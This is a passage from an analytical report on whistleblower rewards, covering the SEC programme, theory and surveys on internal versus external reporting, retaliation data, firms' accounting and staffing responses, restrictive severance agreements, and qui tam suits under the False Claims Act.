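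The SEC stopped publishing this share in 2022, just as the programme became large enough for it to be meaningful. As Platt notes, the SEC did not explain why. The report for 2025 also omits the share.

### Why a reward could increase internal reporting

In Iwasaki's mathematical model, rewarding either internal or external reporting can increase the other, up to a point, whereas the crowding-out objection assumes that the two compete. An employee who notices a crime that is about to happen or already under way can report it at once to an honest compliance department, which then makes the crime harder to carry out. The firm decides whether to go ahead. If it does, she can take the evidence to a regulator, at some cost to herself, and collect a reward. She also suffers if the crime goes on, for example from guilt about the people it harms.

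In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, the employee loses 50 if she reports outside, 20 if she reports inside, and 100 if the crime continues. The firm will abandon the crime only if she has reported it inside and the firm believes she would otherwise report it outside.

When the reward is below 50, going outside costs her more than it pays. The firm knows this and ignores her internal report, so she would pay 20 for nothing. Once the reward passes 50, the threat becomes credible and an internal report stops the crime. It costs her 20 and spares her the loss of 100. If she instead lets the crime happen and then collects the reward, she ends up with the reward minus 50 minus 100. Reporting inside is better for her as long as

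−20 ≥ reward − 150

which is true for any reward up to 130. Above that she does better by keeping quiet inside the firm and going straight to the regulator.

| Reward | Says nothing to anyone | Reports inside | Goes straight outside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −100 | −120 | −120 | Silence |
| 90 | −100 | −20 | −60 | Inside |
| 150 | −100 | −20 | 0 | Outside |

In the full model the costs vary between employees, and the firm's gain from the crime varies too, so the sharp thresholds become a curve. An employee reports inside if

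cost of reporting inside ≤ (fall in the chance of the crime) × (personal loss avoided − expected net reward given up)

With no reward, the first bracket is zero because the firm has no reason to act on an internal report. As the reward grows, the first bracket becomes positive and internal reporting rises, but the second bracket shrinks. Eventually the second bracket falls to zero or below, and nobody reports inside. If inspectors have a small chance of finding the crime on their own, some employees report inside even without a reward, but internal reporting still rises with the reward before it falls.

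The best reward for society can be higher than the one that produces the most internal reporting. In Iwasaki's numerical example, the chance of an internal report peaks at 21% with a reward of 10. Society does best with a reward of 13, at which his formula gives about 18%, because the additional deterrence from outside reports outweighs the loss of internal reports.

The model gives a good reason to doubt that rewards must damage internal reporting, but it can't show whether the SEC's awards do, because nobody knows where they lie on the curve. The reward in the model is an expected value, the amount multiplied by the chance of getting it. That may be a few thousand dollars for an employee with a vague suspicion, too little to make the threat credible, but millions for a finance manager with copies of two sets of accounts, more than enough to give her a reason to bypass the hotline. The same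 programme could therefore encourage internal reports from some employees and discourage them from others.

Much also depends on the assumption that the compliance department is honest. If the department answers to the executive committing the fraud, an internal report only warns him, whatever the reward.

Some firms have tried to discourage employees from reporting outside by raising the cost of doing so. In the example above, if that cost rose from 50 to 100, the employee would stay silent for any reward below 100. An SEC rule forbids firms to impede employees from contacting the agency, and the SEC brought four cases under it in fiscal 2017. More than 1,000 people leaving the asset manager BlackRock signed agreements giving up any whistleblower award in return for their separation payments. Former employees of the technology company NeuStar could lose all but $100 of their severance pay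 if they disparaged the firm to the SEC. After the SEC requested documents, the bank HomeStreet asked staff to confirm that they were not the whistleblower. BlackRock paid a penalty of $340,000, NeuStar $180,000 and HomeStreet $500,000, though HomeStreet's penalty also covered improper accounting. These firms evidently took the prospect of outside reports seriously, but they responded by trying to prevent them rather than by improving their hotlines.

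### Asking people what they would do

In a study published in 2025, Iwasaki asked people how a reward would affect their choice between reporting inside and outside the firm. In January 2020, he recruited 474 US adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept the 315 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each imagined being an assistant manager at a car maker who finds that new cars lack a device to reduce harmful emissions. A supervisor has done nothing about it. The manager has enough evidence to go to the compliance department now but would need another four weeks to persuade a regulator, and could face retaliation either way.

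When no reward was mentioned, 82.5% of respondents said they would probably report to the compliance department, and 75.2% said they would probably report to the regulator. Of the 78 people who were not inclined to go to the regulator, 57 (73%) said a reward of $200,000 or less would change their minds.

Iwasaki then asked how large a reward it would take to stop them from going to the compliance department first, if a successful internal report meant losing the money. Of the 315, 177 (56%) said they would always report inside first. The share was 61% among people who had divided money relatively generously with a stranger in a separate test and 45% among those who had favoured themselves.

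He concluded that crowding out is weaker than critics believe and is no reason to reject rewards. He may be right about its strength, but the same answers suggest that a $200,000 reward would deter 29% of people from reporting internally first, a large enough loss of early warnings to matter to a compliance department. The SEC's average award in fiscal 2025 was much larger, at about $1.25 million, though a whistleblower has to allow for the chance of getting nothing.

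Respondents earned 60 cents for a six-minute survey and risked nothing by saying they would report, so they may have overstated both their willingness to report and their preference for reporting internally. They all saw the same scenario and stated the reward they would want. A stronger design would have randomly assigned them different rewards and compared their choices. The scenario also involved missing emission devices, which harm the public in a way that false accounts do not, and Iwasaki is unsure whether the results extend beyond environmental crime.

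The survey also held the firm's behaviour constant. In his model, internal reporting rises because firms take complaints more seriously once the outside threat is real, and a questionnaire to individuals cannot measure that change. The study therefore tests only the part of the theory in which rewards reduce internal reporting, and the part in which firms' responses increase it still lacks a direct test.

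### Digital Realty v. Somers

Money is only one factor in the choice. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property investment company Digital Realty, told senior managers that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls and hidden millions of dollars in cost overruns on a development in Hong Kong. The company dismissed him. He had never contacted the SEC, but he sued under the part of Dodd-Frank that forbids retaliation against whistleblowers.

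The courts of appeals disagreed about such cases. A 2011 SEC rule extended the protection to employees who reported only inside the firm, and two courts accepted the SEC's reading of the act while a third rejected it. *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers* (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2025) explains how the Supreme Court resolved the dispute in February 2018. The Court held that it had to follow the act's explicit definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", and that Somers did not meet this definition.

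Employees who report only inside still have the weaker protection of section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. But the ruling put the programme's award rules in conflict with its protection against retaliation. The 120-day rule lets an employee wait for her firm to respond before she contacts the SEC without hurting her claim to an award, but she has no protection under Dodd-Frank while she waits. If her firm dismisses her in the second week, reporting to the SEC afterwards does not give her Dodd-Frank protection against that dismissal. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell her to contact the SEC before she reports inside, or on the same day.

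Before the ruling, the SEC had warned that employees would be less likely to report internally without an assurance of protection. In the simplified model, a greater risk of retaliation raises the cost of an internal report. If that cost went from 20 to 60, the employee would start to bypass her firm at a reward of 90 instead of 130. In December 2020 the SEC changed its rules to match the ruling, and in *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022), Holland & Knight expected the change to encourage people to go to the agency first.

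Tips rose in the year of the ruling. The SEC received 5,282 in the year to September 2018, up 18% from 4,484 the year before, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. The previous year's growth was 6.3%, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Whistleblower Program Continues Surge* (2017). At that rate, the SEC would have received about 4,770 tips, roughly 500 fewer than it did. The SEC suggested only that the ruling may have accounted for part of the rise.

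The rise in tips may also have come from news of large awards, which could have attracted tips even if the Court had ruled the other way. *Debevoise Discusses SEC's Record Year for Whistleblowers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that the SEC awarded more than $168 million that year, more than in all previous years combined. Investors and other outsiders also send tips, and the ruling gave them no new reason to do so. Comparing tips from employees with tips from outsiders before and after February 2018 would help separate the two explanations, but the published totals combine the two groups. The totals also don't show whether the additional tipsters had stopped using their firms' hotlines or were using both channels, which the ruling made prudent.

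### Who suffers retaliation

Campaigners who want Congress to reverse the ruling often cite data from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. The paper examined 102 retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank from 2010 to 2018. In 91% the employee alleged retaliation for reporting only inside the firm, in 5% for reporting only to the government, and in 4% for both. Courts or agencies had found illegal retaliation in 19 cases, 18 of them involving employees who had reported only inside the firm. The paper concludes that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

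A high share of internal reporters among retaliation victims does not show that reporting inside is riskier. If nearly everyone who reports does so inside, nearly all the victims will be internal reporters, even if the risk is the same for everyone. Suppose 1,900 employees report only inside and 100 report only to the government, and firms retaliate against one in twenty of each group. Internal reporters then make up 95 of the 100 victims. If the risk doubles for those who go to the government, the number of external victims rises from 5 to 10, and internal reporters still make up about 90% of the total although they are half as likely to suffer retaliation.

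To compare the risks, we would need to know how many people reported each way. There were about 18 times as many inside-only cases as outside-only ones, so internal reporters faced the higher risk only if there were fewer than about 18 of them for every employee who went to the government alone. The 102 cases don't show that ratio. They also include only disputes that reached a published decision, which leaves out employees who settled or never sued.

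By contrast, Andreadakis and Kafteranis cite several studies suggesting that people who follow internal procedures are less likely to suffer retaliation, because colleagues and managers increasingly regard internal complaints as legitimate rather than disloyal. This comparison is also hard to interpret, because employees often report outside the firm only after a dispute at work has turned bitter. External reporters do have a clear advantage in being able to contact the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, since a firm cannot easily punish someone it has not identified.

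The 91% figure still supports a narrower argument. Whatever the relative risks, the employees in those cases had told only their firms, so after *Digital Realty* people in their position would have no claim under Dodd-Frank.

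## How firms changed accounting, controls and staffing under the SEC programme

In Iwasaki's model, rewards increase internal reporting only because firms start to take complaints seriously. Firms do not publish how they handle complaints, so researchers have looked for signs of this change in what outsiders can observe: accounts, disclosures of weak controls, executives' share trades and the location of staff. Most of these studies find better accounting at US companies after the programme began in 2011. One finds that foreign companies shifted accounting jobs away from the United States and that their accounting got worse.

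### Firms that already faced state whistleblower laws

The programme covered every listed US company at almost the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. In a 2022 study, Berger and Lee used state law to find one. Fraud against shareholders does not count as fraud against the government under the federal False Claims Act, but it can count as fraud against a state under state law, because state pension funds own shares. If a company inflates its profits and a state pension fund overpays for its stock, an employee may be able to file a qui tam suit on the state's behalf. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough for this. Another 11 had laws limited to fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 22 had none.

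The comparison firms were partly owned by pension funds in the states with broad laws, so they already faced paid whistleblowers before 2011. The treated firms had no such shareholders, and the SEC's programme was a new threat to them. If rewards deter fraud, accounting should have improved more at the treated firms.

Berger and Lee also needed a measure of fraud that does not depend on detection. They used the F-score, which estimates the probability of a misstatement from a firm's published accounts. It is based on the firm's performance, its outside financing and its accruals, which are revenues and costs recorded before or after the cash changes hands. A company selling new shares while its unpaid customer invoices grow quickly would tend to have a high score.

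The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the treated firms relative to the comparison firms, depending on the statistical model. These are relative falls, so an estimated probability of 10% would fall to between 7.8% and 8.8%. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches, the data covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, and audit fees did not change significantly.

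In a second test, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 11.5% after firms became exposed to a broad state law, and it fell further where the law offered whistleblowers more money. States had adopted these laws at different times since 1987, so a single national event is less likely to explain this result than to explain the Dodd-Frank result.

The main estimate has some weaknesses. The years before the programme coincided with the financial crisis, and the F-score depends partly on business performance and fundraising. If the two groups of firms recovered from the crisis at different speeds, their scores would have diverged even without rewards. Pension funds also do not choose shares at random. On the other hand, the comparison firms also became subject to the SEC's programme, and if it deterred some fraud there, the estimate understates the full effect.

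Berger and Lee also estimate how much fraud the programme prevents. They take an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, apply a 17% reduction (the middle of their range) and conclude that 1.9% of large companies avoid fraud because of the programme. They assume that a 17% fall in the score means 17% fewer frauds, but a company can lower its score by recording revenue more cautiously, even if it was never committing fraud.

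### Aggressive accounts and disclosed weaknesses

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu studied a milder problem, accounts that stretch the rules without necessarily breaking them. They summarise a 2017 draft of their work in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Every firm has accruals. For example, a shop fitter that finishes a job in December and gets paid in March records the revenue in December. Wiedman and Zhu estimated each company's normal accruals from its cash flows, sales and equipment, and treated the rest as abnormal. Large abnormal accruals can mean that a company booked revenue too early, or that it overstated its costs in a good year to report better profits in a bad one.

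In data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals at US companies were about 11% lower after the programme began, and they fell more than at Canadian companies. They did not fall significantly at healthcare companies, which had long faced paid whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. But healthcare is only one industry, and a real fall is harder to detect in a small group of firms.

Among 224 companies whose internal reporting systems had been rated just before the programme started, those with weaker systems reduced their aggressive accounting more. This fits Iwasaki's theory, since an employee whose company has a poor hotline has more reason to go to the SEC, and her managers have more reason to worry. The same pattern would also appear if these companies simply had more aggressive accounting to correct.

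Jun's *Regulatory Changes and Quality of Corporate Disclosure* reaches a similar conclusion using the first digits of reported figures, which doesn't require a model of normal accruals. In many large sets of figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or adjusted figures often depart from this pattern. In a sample of 10,192 yearly reports, company accounts moved closer to the pattern after Dodd-Frank. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, though the forecasts became slightly less precise, perhaps because a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong.

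This evidence does not show what happened inside the firms. Berger and Lee suppose that worried managers tightened their controls to find fraud before a whistleblower did, but they did not observe the firms' controls. The accounts would have improved just as much if a finance director had stopped inflating revenue and changed nothing else.

Wiedman and Zhu provide somewhat more direct evidence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to disclose serious weaknesses in their controls, and they disclosed fewer after the SEC's programme began. They also disclosed fewer weaknesses in their compliance systems, including hotlines. As with hotline reports, the count depends partly on how many weaknesses companies admit to. Whistleblower rewards should make it riskier to hide a known weakness, which is a reason to think the fall reflects better controls. But disclosures may already have been declining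 as companies fixed the problems that the first Sarbanes-Oxley assessments had exposed. The disclosures also don't show whether more employees used the hotlines.

### Bookkeeping errors and bribery enforcement

Evidence from enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 comes closer to measuring controls directly. The act forbids companies to bribe foreign officials and requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate controls. The government can win a civil case about a company's books without proving that anyone intended to break the law. US authorities brought 53 successful prosecutions under the act up to 2004 and more than 300 in the following 15 years, over a third of them against foreign companies.

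Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, examined how often companies corrected their published accounts because of clerical errors. These errors are unintentional, so fewer corrections are more likely to reflect better bookkeeping than better concealment. After 2004, the yearly chance of a correction fell by 0.6 percentage points at companies with operations in highly corrupt countries, relative to companies without them. About 0.3% of all companies made such a correction in a typical year, so those with operations in highly corrupt countries probably started well above the average. The estimate may also rest on a small number of corrections.

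The exposed companies also became 7.5 percentage points less likely than the others to report weak controls. This figure is only descriptive, because most companies did not have to report on their controls until November 2004, so there is no earlier trend to compare. The clerical-error result is also uncertain because Sarbanes-Oxley forced companies to review their controls just as bribery enforcement increased, and the review may have changed more at complicated multinationals. That result was similar when the researchers allowed for different trends at large and small companies, which answers part of this objection.

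Some companies responded by avoiding risky countries. Foreign companies within reach of US law cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16% more than foreign companies outside its reach, and the reduction came mainly from companies whose characteristics predicted weak controls. Those that still bought businesses there took about 43 days longer to complete the purchase. A company that leaves a country will pay fewer bribes there, even if its hotline and accounting have not improved.

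### The companies that opposed the programme

Hundreds of companies raised the crowding-out objection before the SEC adopted its rules in 2011. Vishal Baloria, Carol Marquardt and Christine Wiedman tested it in a 2017 study by assessing those companies' own reporting systems. They scored each company's published code of ethics on how strongly it emphasised reporting, how independent its reporting channels were of management, and how well it protected people who reported. They paired each company that had lobbied against the rules with one of similar size in the same industry that had not.

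The companies that lobbied had weaker systems. In a draft of the study with 188 pairs, they averaged 9.1 points out of 18, compared with 10.8 for the others. They put less emphasis on employee reporting, and their channels were less independent, so a complaint was more likely to reach the managers it might concern. Wiedman and Zhu recount that US companies' share prices rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks around the main dates in the programme's development, which suggests investors expected the programme to do more good than harm.

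The result weakens the companies' argument, since the systems they wanted to protect were worse than average. It does not refute the argument, because rewards could still draw employees away from a mediocre hotline. The scores also rate only documents, so a programme that existed only on paper would have scored highly if its code was well written. Soltes's calls to hotlines showed how far practice can differ from the code. "Lobbying" is also a strong word for what most of these companies did, since in the draft 156 of the 188 had signed one letter from an association of in-house lawyers.

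Jacob Raleigh used the same split between companies to study insider trading, in which executives trade on information the public does not have. Insider trading is harder for a colleague to report than false accounts, because one person can do it alone and leave few documents. His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, covers 19,999 share purchases by top executives from 2007 to 2014. Executives who trade on secret information should make unusually high profits on their purchases, so a fall in those profits suggests less insider trading.

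After Dodd-Frank, executives' profits from trading their own companies' shares fell at companies that had lobbied against the programme, relative to those that had not. The difference was 0.05% to 0.10% a day, or $50 to $100 a day on a $100,000 purchase. Raleigh found similar results when comparing companies with weak and strong internal reporting systems. Executives also became less likely to buy just before good news and to sell just before bad news.

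Raleigh assumes that companies lobbied to protect their executives' private benefits. This assumption is doubtful if most of them only signed a lawyers' letter, but the similar result for companies with weak reporting systems does not depend on it. He uses the strength of those systems only to sort the companies, so the study does not show whether any of the systems improved. Executives may have stopped because they feared a colleague would report them, or because company lawyers began to check their trades more carefully.

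### Foreign companies and their US accountants

A firm may respond to the threat of whistleblowers by improving its accounts, or by employing fewer potential whistleblowers within the regulator's reach. A US company cannot easily move its accounting department abroad, but a multinational with its headquarters elsewhere has more choice about where its accountants work.

Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, studied 2,615 listed companies that operated in the United States but had headquarters elsewhere. The whistleblower programme applied to the 965 that had registered with the SEC, for example because their shares traded on a US exchange. The other 1,650 formed the comparison group. A commercial database of employment records showed where each company's accountants worked from 2005 to 2015. Because the registered companies were larger, more profitable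 and more international, the researchers gave more weight to comparison companies that resembled them.

On average, 22.8% of a company's accountants worked in the United States. After the programme began, this share fell by 1.6 percentage points at registered companies relative to the others, which is 7.0% of the average. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010. The fall was specific to accountants:

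| Measure | Change at registered companies relative to the others |
|---|---|
| US share of accountants | −1.6 points (7.0% of the average) |
| US share of newly hired accountants | −2.1 points (about 11%) |
| US share of departing accountants | −1.3 points (6.4%) |
| US share of other staff | No significant change |
| US share of sales | No significant change |

The companies hired fewer accountants in the United States but kept more of those they had, especially senior ones. This pattern fits an effort to avoid tips to the SEC better than it fits ordinary downsizing, because a dismissed accountant leaves with what she knows and has less reason to be loyal.

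The cuts were also deeper at companies that had more to gain from them: those that did more of their business in corrupt countries, earned more of their sales in the United States, or had no operations in countries that had agreed to share information with the SEC. When hiring accountants, the registered companies favoured their home countries if those countries were more corrupt or had no such agreement.

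The SEC also pays foreign whistleblowers, so people in jobs that firms move abroad can still receive awards. But US law generally does not protect foreigners working abroad from retaliation, and some would break their own country's laws by sending company information to the SEC. The agency also has limited power to compel testimony or documents from people in other countries.

Registered companies' financial reporting worsened relative to the comparison group on both abnormal accruals and the F-score, the measure on which US companies had improved. The decline was greater at companies with a large US business. SEC investigations of the registered companies fell from 2.05% of company-years before the programme to 0.96% afterwards. This drop could mean that the companies behaved better, hid misconduct more successfully or faced less scrutiny from the SEC, but their worse financial reporting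 counts against the first explanation.

The staffing result is good evidence that companies adjusted to the programme, but the effect is small. At a company with 100 accountants worldwide, 1.6 points is one or two people, too few to explain a halving of investigations. The study also counts payroll and billing clerks as accountants, and companies often move their work to cheaper countries. If registered companies happened to move this work faster after 2010, the result would be biased. The decline already appears in the 2010 figures, although Dodd-Frank became law only in late July of that year. That is quick for a change that came mainly from hiring. Job advertisements support the researchers' timing, since registered companies began to post fewer US accounting jobs that summer, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

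### Restricting what employees know

Moving accountants is one way a manager who fears whistleblowers can reduce the number of people who know enough to report him. He can also split up tasks, limit access to records or keep decisions out of writing. Lin and colleagues draw on a theoretical paper by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng, in which whistleblower rewards can make a company less transparent because managers respond in this way.

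An invented example shows why the response can more than cancel the effect of the reward. Suppose 10 accountants can see a fraud and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A reward doubles each accountant's chance to 10%, which raises the total to 65%. The finance director then rearranges the work so that only three accountants can see the whole transaction. The chance of a report is now

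1 − 0.90³ ≈ 27%

This is lower than it was before the reward existed. The company is also worse at finding honest mistakes, because seven people who might have noticed them can no longer see the figures.

In Nan and Zheng's theory, as Lin and colleagues present it, the outcome depends on how much the reward increases the risk of whistleblowing. A moderate increase mostly makes managers behave better, but a large one leads them to put so much effort into controlling information that the net effect is harmful. Lin and colleagues use this theory to explain why their results differ from the gains at US companies. They argue that US companies were already better governed, so the programme raised their risk only moderately, while foreign companies faced a larger increase and could use their international offices to avoid it.

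The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that companies evade when it is easy, whatever the quality of their governance. US companies may also restrict information in ways that employment records do not capture. Their accounts could have improved on average even if some of them became more secretive.

### Agreements that discourage reporting

Companies can usually reorganise their accounting departments legally, but they have less freedom to silence people who already know about possible violations. SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which the agency used to penalise BlackRock and NeuStar, also prohibits enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to keep someone from contacting the agency.

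By October 2023, the SEC had brought nearly two dozen cases against employers under the rule, five of them in the preceding fiscal year, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023). Most concerned the wording of agreements with employees. In September 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven companies at once, with penalties totalling $3 million, according to the National Law Review. Individual penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1.39 million, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. The SEC did not have to show that the companies had enforced the clauses or that the clauses had kept any employee quiet.

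Those cases focused on clauses in which employees gave up their right to an award. A former employee who signed one may still be free to contact the SEC, but she would bear all the risks of doing so with no award. By Iwasaki's reasoning, the clause also gives the firm less reason to listen to her while she still works there.

There is some evidence that companies rewrote their contracts. The seven companies changed their agreements and told the affected employees that they were free to contact the SEC and collect an award. The shoe retailer Foot Locker phased out its waiver and then removed it before SEC staff got in touch, according to the law firm Troutman (2026), so enforcement against other companies may have influenced it. The SEC still fined it $148,000 in May 2026. About 148 departing employees had signed the agreements between 2020 and 2024 (*In re Foot Locker*, 2026), so the penalty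 was roughly $1,000 per signature. It was the first such case under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, after a significant number under his predecessor (Regulatory Oversight, *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections*, 2026).

Rewriting a contract does not always remove obstacles to reporting. The investment firm Two Sigma's agreement with departing employees preserved their right to report to government agencies but required them to disclose complaints they had already made. According to the National Law Review, the SEC decided that this protection was insufficient because it covered only future complaints.

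These cases cannot show how common such clauses are, because they cover only companies the SEC chose to pursue. A random sample of severance agreements from before and after the first case in 2015 would give a better answer. The penalties are also small enough that a company hiding a serious fraud might reasonably risk a $148,000 fine to keep people silent.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

SEC awards to whistleblowers fell from more than $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million in fiscal 2025, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen. Much of the difference comes from one award of about $98 million that two people shared in 2024. In fiscal 2025 the SEC also refused awards to 275 people, more than five times as many as it paid.

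Tips rose by 8% in 2025, from about 24,980 in 2024. But the two people who sent so many of the 2025 tips had sent even more the year before, over 14,000. Without them, tips rose by more than a third, from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, so informants evidently had not lost interest in the programme.

Awards then recovered, and in the year to September 2026 they more than doubled from the previous year, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Enforcement continued to decline, with the SEC bringing 348 actions and obtaining about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's enforcement leaders say they do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts.

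Awards and enforcement can move in opposite directions because the awards made in 2026 mostly reflect older cases. The number of new cases is a better guide than awards to the risk facing a manager deciding today whether to inflate revenue. The studies that found improved accounts at US companies use data that end in 2014, so they cannot show whether the programme deters as much fraud when the SEC brings fewer cases. Fewer cases also mean fewer chances of an award for whistleblowers, who can receive one only if the SEC brings a case.

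## Healthcare fraud: employee lawsuits and Medicare audits

Unlike an SEC whistleblower, an employee can sue her employer under the False Claims Act even if the government decides not to. Congress passed the act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986, mainly because of abuses by defence contractors. Most of the money recovered under the act now comes from healthcare. Medicare pays hospitals and doctors according to what they report about their own work, and it keeps records of their claims. Researchers can therefore track billing after a lawsuit or an audit much more closely than they can track accounting fraud, but the records don't show whether employees used a hotline.

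### How a qui tam suit works

Suppose a billing clerk finds that her hospital has charged Medicare $2 million for treatments it never gave. To sue, she needs a lawyer, because courts do not let these whistleblowers represent themselves. The lawyer may agree to work for a share of the award. They file the complaint under seal, so the government can read it but the hospital and the public cannot. If she discusses the case publicly, the court can dismiss it.

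The Justice Department then investigates in secret. It interviews the clerk and other witnesses and can demand the hospital's records, and the hospital may then guess that it is under investigation. The department has 60 days to investigate but can ask for extensions of six months at a time. Most cases stay sealed for about two years (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*).

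At the end of the investigation, the department decides whether to join the case, which it does about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the clerk can continue alone. The hospital receives the complaint only after this decision. To win, the clerk or the government must show that the hospital more likely than not knowingly made false claims. Few cases reach trial, because weak ones are usually dismissed and strong ones are usually settled.

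A hospital that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In the clerk's case, that would be $6 million before penalties. She would receive 15% to 25% of that ($0.9 million to $1.5 million) if the department had joined her case, or 25% to 30% ($1.5 million to $1.8 million) if she had won without it.

Only successful suits bring these rewards, and most suits fail. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, counted 3,269 completed healthcare suits, of which only 36% recovered any money. The median settlement was $1.5 million and the mean was $22.7 million, so a few very large settlements account for much of the total.

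The act also blocks a suit that repeats one someone else has already filed. It has no equivalent of the SEC's 120-day rule, which protects an employee's priority while she waits for her firm to respond. If the clerk waits three months for the compliance department and a colleague files first, she can lose her whole claim. In theory, this gives her a stronger reason to avoid the hotline than the SEC's rules do.

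### Record recoveries and a constitutional challenge

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the highest annual total on record, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Healthcare accounted for more than $5.7 billion, and whistleblower (qui tam) suits across all industries for more than $5.3 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, about a third more than the previous record of 980, set the year before.

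The government has not collected all of this money. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes judgments still on appeal, including one for $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen. Without that judgment the total would be about $5.2 billion.

Defendants have also asked the courts to abolish qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on behalf of the United States. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling that such a person acts as a federal officer without the appointment the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for the region, vacated that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing" position (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026).

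The ruling left the Florida judge to decide whether the suits take away executive power that the Constitution gives to the president, or interfere with his duty to see that the laws are carried out. Challenges are also pending in two other appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue, but Ropes & Gray, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), expects the ruling to delay a decision there because it avoids a disagreement between the appeals courts. Suits can go ahead for now, but an employee who files one today runs some risk that the courts will end such suits before hers is over.

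### What employees did before they sued

In 2010 the National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, sent the SEC a report on how qui tam suits affected internal compliance. Of the 107 whistleblowers it counted, 96 (90%) had first reported inside their firms. The group concluded that rewards had "no impact" on employees' willingness to report internally.

The count cannot support that conclusion, because every employee in it had the prospect of a reward. Like the SEC's 83% figure, it also leaves out employees whose firms fixed the problem and those who gave up.

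The same year, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello published interviews with people who had brought qui tam suits against pharmaceutical companies. Nearly all the insiders among them had first raised the problem at work, by telling a superior, filing a formal complaint or both. Few had intended to sue. They said the company's response to their internal report eventually led them to do so.

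This account is useful evidence about how an internal complaint turns into a lawsuit, but it is also what we would expect to hear from people who had been through long litigation and might not want to seem motivated by money. The interviews cover a few cases in one industry and leave out companies that took a complaint seriously and stopped the conduct.

Dey and her co-authors examined a much larger group and found a much lower rate of internal reporting. They read the court documents for 1,335 suits by employees. Among the 1,666 pairs of an employee and a suit, the employee had reported internally first in 897 (54%). They counted an internal report only if the documents described one unambiguously, and a complaint about false bills need not mention what the employee told her manager. The true share is therefore probably above 54%, but we don't know whether it is close to 90%.

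Employees who reported inside seldom used the hotline. The documents mention 1,281 uses of an internal channel:

| Channel | Times used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | 481 | 37.5% |
| Direct supervisor | 441 | 34.4% |
| Colleague | 130 | 10.1% |
| Legal or compliance staff | 124 | 9.7% |
| Human resources | 50 | 3.9% |
| Hotline | 31 | 2.4% |
| Internal auditor | 24 | 1.9% |

Dey and colleagues give explanations for this pattern other than hotlines being useless. Many of the firms were private and had no legal duty to run a hotline. Firms may also have been more likely to solve problems reported through a hotline, and solved problems would not have led to lawsuits. Broken hotlines are a third possibility, but Soltes found too few blocked channels to explain much of the pattern.

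According to the employees who sued, most of these firms responded badly to internal reports. Of the 897 employees who had reported internally, 61% said the firm ignored the problem, 10% said it tried to cover it up, and only 6% described an internal investigation. The documents didn't describe the firm's response to the rest. Of the same 897 employees, 505 (56%) said the firm had fired them, and about 31% reported no retaliation. The study's own figure for dismissals is 37% because it divides by all 1,355 recorded outcomes, and one employee could have several.

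These percentages are weak evidence of how firms in general treat complaints. A firm that investigates properly is less likely to face a suit, so the sample consists largely of firms that didn't. In the cases that reached a court, however, the firm often seems to have had a warning from its own staff and not acted on it.

An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), reported that employees were less likely to report internally first when their firm had weaker governance. Such firms were also less likely to open an investigation and more likely to retaliate, so employees who skipped internal reporting may have judged their employers correctly. Their suits were no weaker, since about 31% ended in a settlement, compared with 25% of suits by employees who had reported internally.

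### When rewards became larger

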